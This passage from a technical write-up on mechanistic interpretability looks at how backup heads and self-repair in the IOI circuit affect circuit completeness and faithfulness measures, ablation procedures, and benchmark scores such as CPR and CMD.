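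Combining noising with denoising doesn't make B easier to find. In Chen and colleagues' OR gate, both inputs are active in the clean run, and denoising finds each of them because either clean activation can restore the output. B outputs zero in the clean run, so inserting that output into a corrupted run restores nothing, and noising B has no effect either. The combined method should therefore find duplicated signals but miss a backup that stays inactive until another head fails. The real IOI backups are easier to find than B because most of them do something in the clean run.

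### Adding the backups to a circuit

Gong and colleagues tested whether adding backups makes a circuit respond to damage more like the full model. They knocked out the three name movers, $S$, and compared the drop in the circuit's logit difference with the drop in the model's:

$$D(C) = \big|\,[F(M) - F(M \setminus S)] - [F(C) - F(C \setminus S)]\,\big|$$

The primary circuit, without backups, had an incompleteness of 0.47, and the documented circuit had 0.30. Adding the eight heads chosen by conditional co-ablation to the primary circuit gave 0.24, so by this measure these heads completed the circuit slightly better than the documented backups did.

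They also checked whether each set of eight added heads does the same job as the documented backups. They knocked out the name movers together with the added heads, and measured how far the resulting logit difference was from the one they got by knocking out the name movers together with the documented backups.

| Heads added to the primary circuit | Documented backups among them | Incompleteness | Distance from documented knockout |
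|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.47 | – |
| Documented backups | 8 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 4 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Largest effect after name movers are removed | 1 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop | 0 | 0.31 | 2.70 |
| Co-activation | 3 | 0.40 | 1.79 |
| Random | about 0 | 0.50 | 1.24 |

The cruder method, which ranks heads only by their effect after the name movers are removed, gave the best incompleteness score, 0.18, but only one of the eight heads it selected is a documented backup. The AtP\* heads include no documented backups, yet they score almost the same as the documented set. Evidently, a circuit can respond by the right amount to the loss of the name movers even if it contains the wrong heads.

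The distance measure also has a weakness, because it treats the documented list as correct. The eight documented backups supplied only about half of the compensation in Gong and colleagues' own measurements, so a set that includes other heads could describe the model better. Conditional co-ablation beats random selection by only 0.25 logits on this measure, although that difference is statistically reliable.

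The incompleteness score is much narrower than the completeness criterion. It tests a single $K$, so 0.24 can't be compared with the 3.09 that Wang and colleagues found by searching for the worst case. It also compares drops rather than levels. If removing the name movers lowered the model from 2.6 to 2.3 and the circuit from 1.6 to 1.3, $D$ would be zero, even though the circuit was one logit below the model both before and after the removal.

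### More damage doesn't mean a more complete circuit

The removal test assumes that removing a more complete circuit does more damage, so no ablation should do more damage than removing every head. But in the knockouts by Vaidyanathan and colleagues described earlier, ablating all 144 heads lowered the IOI logit difference by less than ablating the circuit's 26 heads (3.68 against 4.75). The smaller ablation did more damage on 860 of their 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few odd prompts can't explain the result.

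The numbers are easier to interpret as final logit differences. If the clean value is about 3.56, ablating every head leaves about −0.1, so the model has almost no preference between "Mary" and "John". This is expected when the heads carry no information from the original prompt. Ablating only the circuit leaves about −1.2, so the model, running on the other 118 heads, favours "John" by roughly 3 to 1.

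The whole model is trivially faithful and complete because nothing is missing from it, so its incompleteness is zero by Wang and colleagues' criterion. Yet the 26-head circuit would score as more complete than the whole model on the removal test.

A search that maximises removal damage could therefore favour incomplete circuits. Suppose N in the worked example subtracted 0.4 whatever A did. Removing A, N and B would lower the logit from 0.6 to 0. Removing only A and B would lower it to −0.4, so the circuit without N would score higher.

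Wang and colleagues' criterion avoids this when $K = C$, because it compares the damaged model with an empty circuit. Here the gap is $4.75 - 3.68$, or about 1.1 logits. It counts as incompleteness even though the remaining heads make the answer worse, because the circuit doesn't account for what those heads do. Chen and colleagues tested completeness with the removal test, so some of the extra damage they measured could come from leaving harmful connections in place.

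#### Earlier evidence

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a similar result for connections. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that knocking out the entire model had less impact on IOI than knocking out the circuit.

One of their tests removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's score on each prompt is statistically independent of the full model's score. The result doesn't depend on the size of the damage. If the scores are related, in either direction, the rest of the model still contains information relevant to the task. This test would catch leftover heads that push towards the wrong name, as long as the strength of the push varies with the full model's score.

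The IOI circuit failed this independence test, a minimality test, and an equivalence test, which checks whether the circuit and the model outperform each other equally often. A circuit for comparing years also failed all three, while one for induction passed independence and minimality. Two circuits that had been written into models by hand passed all three tests. The tests are strict, and Shi and colleagues stress that even the circuits that failed are far from random parts of the model.

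Their minimality test also treats backups differently than Wang and colleagues' criterion does. It removes one connection at a time, leaving the rest of the circuit intact, and counts the connection as unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than removing a random added connection. A silent backup would fail, because removing it has no effect until another head is also removed. A circuit must include such backups to pass Wang and colleagues' completeness test, so a circuit that fails this minimality test may do so because it includes them.

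#### The result depends on how the circuit is removed

Miller and colleagues list four ways to test a circuit with clean and corrupted activations:

| Prompt | Activations the researcher replaces | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Circuit, with corrupted values | The model fails |
| Corrupted | Circuit, with clean values | The model succeeds |
| Clean | Everything else, with corrupted values | The model succeeds |
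| Corrupted | Everything else, with clean values | The model fails |

The first and last rows both test whether the model fails without the circuit's clean signal, but they treat backups differently. Take the circuit of A and N, which leaves out B. The first test corrupts A and N on the clean prompt and lets B respond, so the logit is 0.3, which shows that the circuit is incomplete. The last test uses the corrupted prompt and freezes everything outside the circuit, so B stays at its clean output of zero and cannot compensate. The logit stays at 0, and the incomplete circuit passes.

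Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier papers and found that no two used the same procedure. They conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit. For example, the IOI circuit's faithfulness gap is 0.46 in Wang and colleagues' test, but 1.44 when Vaidyanathan and colleagues resample-ablate the heads outside the circuit at every position. A claim that a circuit is complete therefore needs to specify the ablation, the prompts and the subsets tested.

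### Does circuit discovery need accurate scores?

Rushing and Nanda offer a reason to worry less about self-repair. A researcher building a circuit only has to decide whether each component is important, not measure its exact effect. They argue that importance is very heavy-tailed, meaning a few components matter far more than the rest. If so, even a large underestimate would leave the same components above the cut-off.

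Suppose three heads have effects of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.01, and the cut-off is 0.05. If later components repair 70% of each effect, the measured values are 0.6, 0.15 and 0.003. All three are too low, but the researcher still keeps the first two heads and drops the third. However, the researcher would wrongly drop a fourth head with an effect of 0.10, because its measured value of 0.03 falls below the cut-off.

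Rushing and Nanda themselves point out the two main exceptions. When repair varies between components, borderline components can end up on the wrong side of the cut-off. On narrow tasks, repair can be complete or even excessive.

The IOI heads allow a rough check of the argument. Of the three name movers and the four backups that resemble them, five still rank in the top 26 under Vaidyanathan and colleagues' noising, so the argument holds for those five. It fails for backup 9.0, whose effect is small to begin with, and for name mover 9.6, whose noising effect has the wrong sign.

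Full repair is a bigger problem in Pythia-410M, where Gupta and colleagues found that ablating a group of retrieval heads slightly improved the model's performance. Any positive cut-off on the ablation effect would discard those heads. Their direct contribution would justify keeping them, which is a good reason to calculate it as well before discarding a late head.

The excluded heads can also matter as a group, even when the distribution has a heavy tail. With the IOI circuit intact, the 118 heads outside it together contribute about 40% of the clean logit difference.

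The argument is weakest for claims that a circuit is complete. A silent backup component has no effect in the clean run, so there is nothing for self-repair to shrink, and even a perfectly accurate measurement would put the component below the cut-off.

Whether the backups belong in the circuit depends on what the circuit is for. A and N explain how the worked example produces 0.6 on an ordinary prompt. If B never acts on such prompts, leaving it out isn't a mistake, because a backup that never operates doesn't explain what happened. But someone who wants to disable the behaviour, or predict what happens when A breaks, needs to include B too.

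### What the benchmark scores reward

The two circuit scores from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark described earlier, CPR and CMD, don't test completeness in this sense, because neither compares the circuit with the model after the same part is knocked out of both. For an OR gate, a circuit with only one of the inputs would recover as much of the model's logit difference as a circuit with both.

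CPR can even be higher for a less complete circuit. In the worked example, A alone gives a logit of 1.0, or 167% of the model's 0.6, while A, N and B together give 100%. Leaving out N therefore raises the score. Under CMD, A alone would score worse for overshooting, but adding B to a circuit of A and N would not improve the score, because the logit is 0.6 with or without B.
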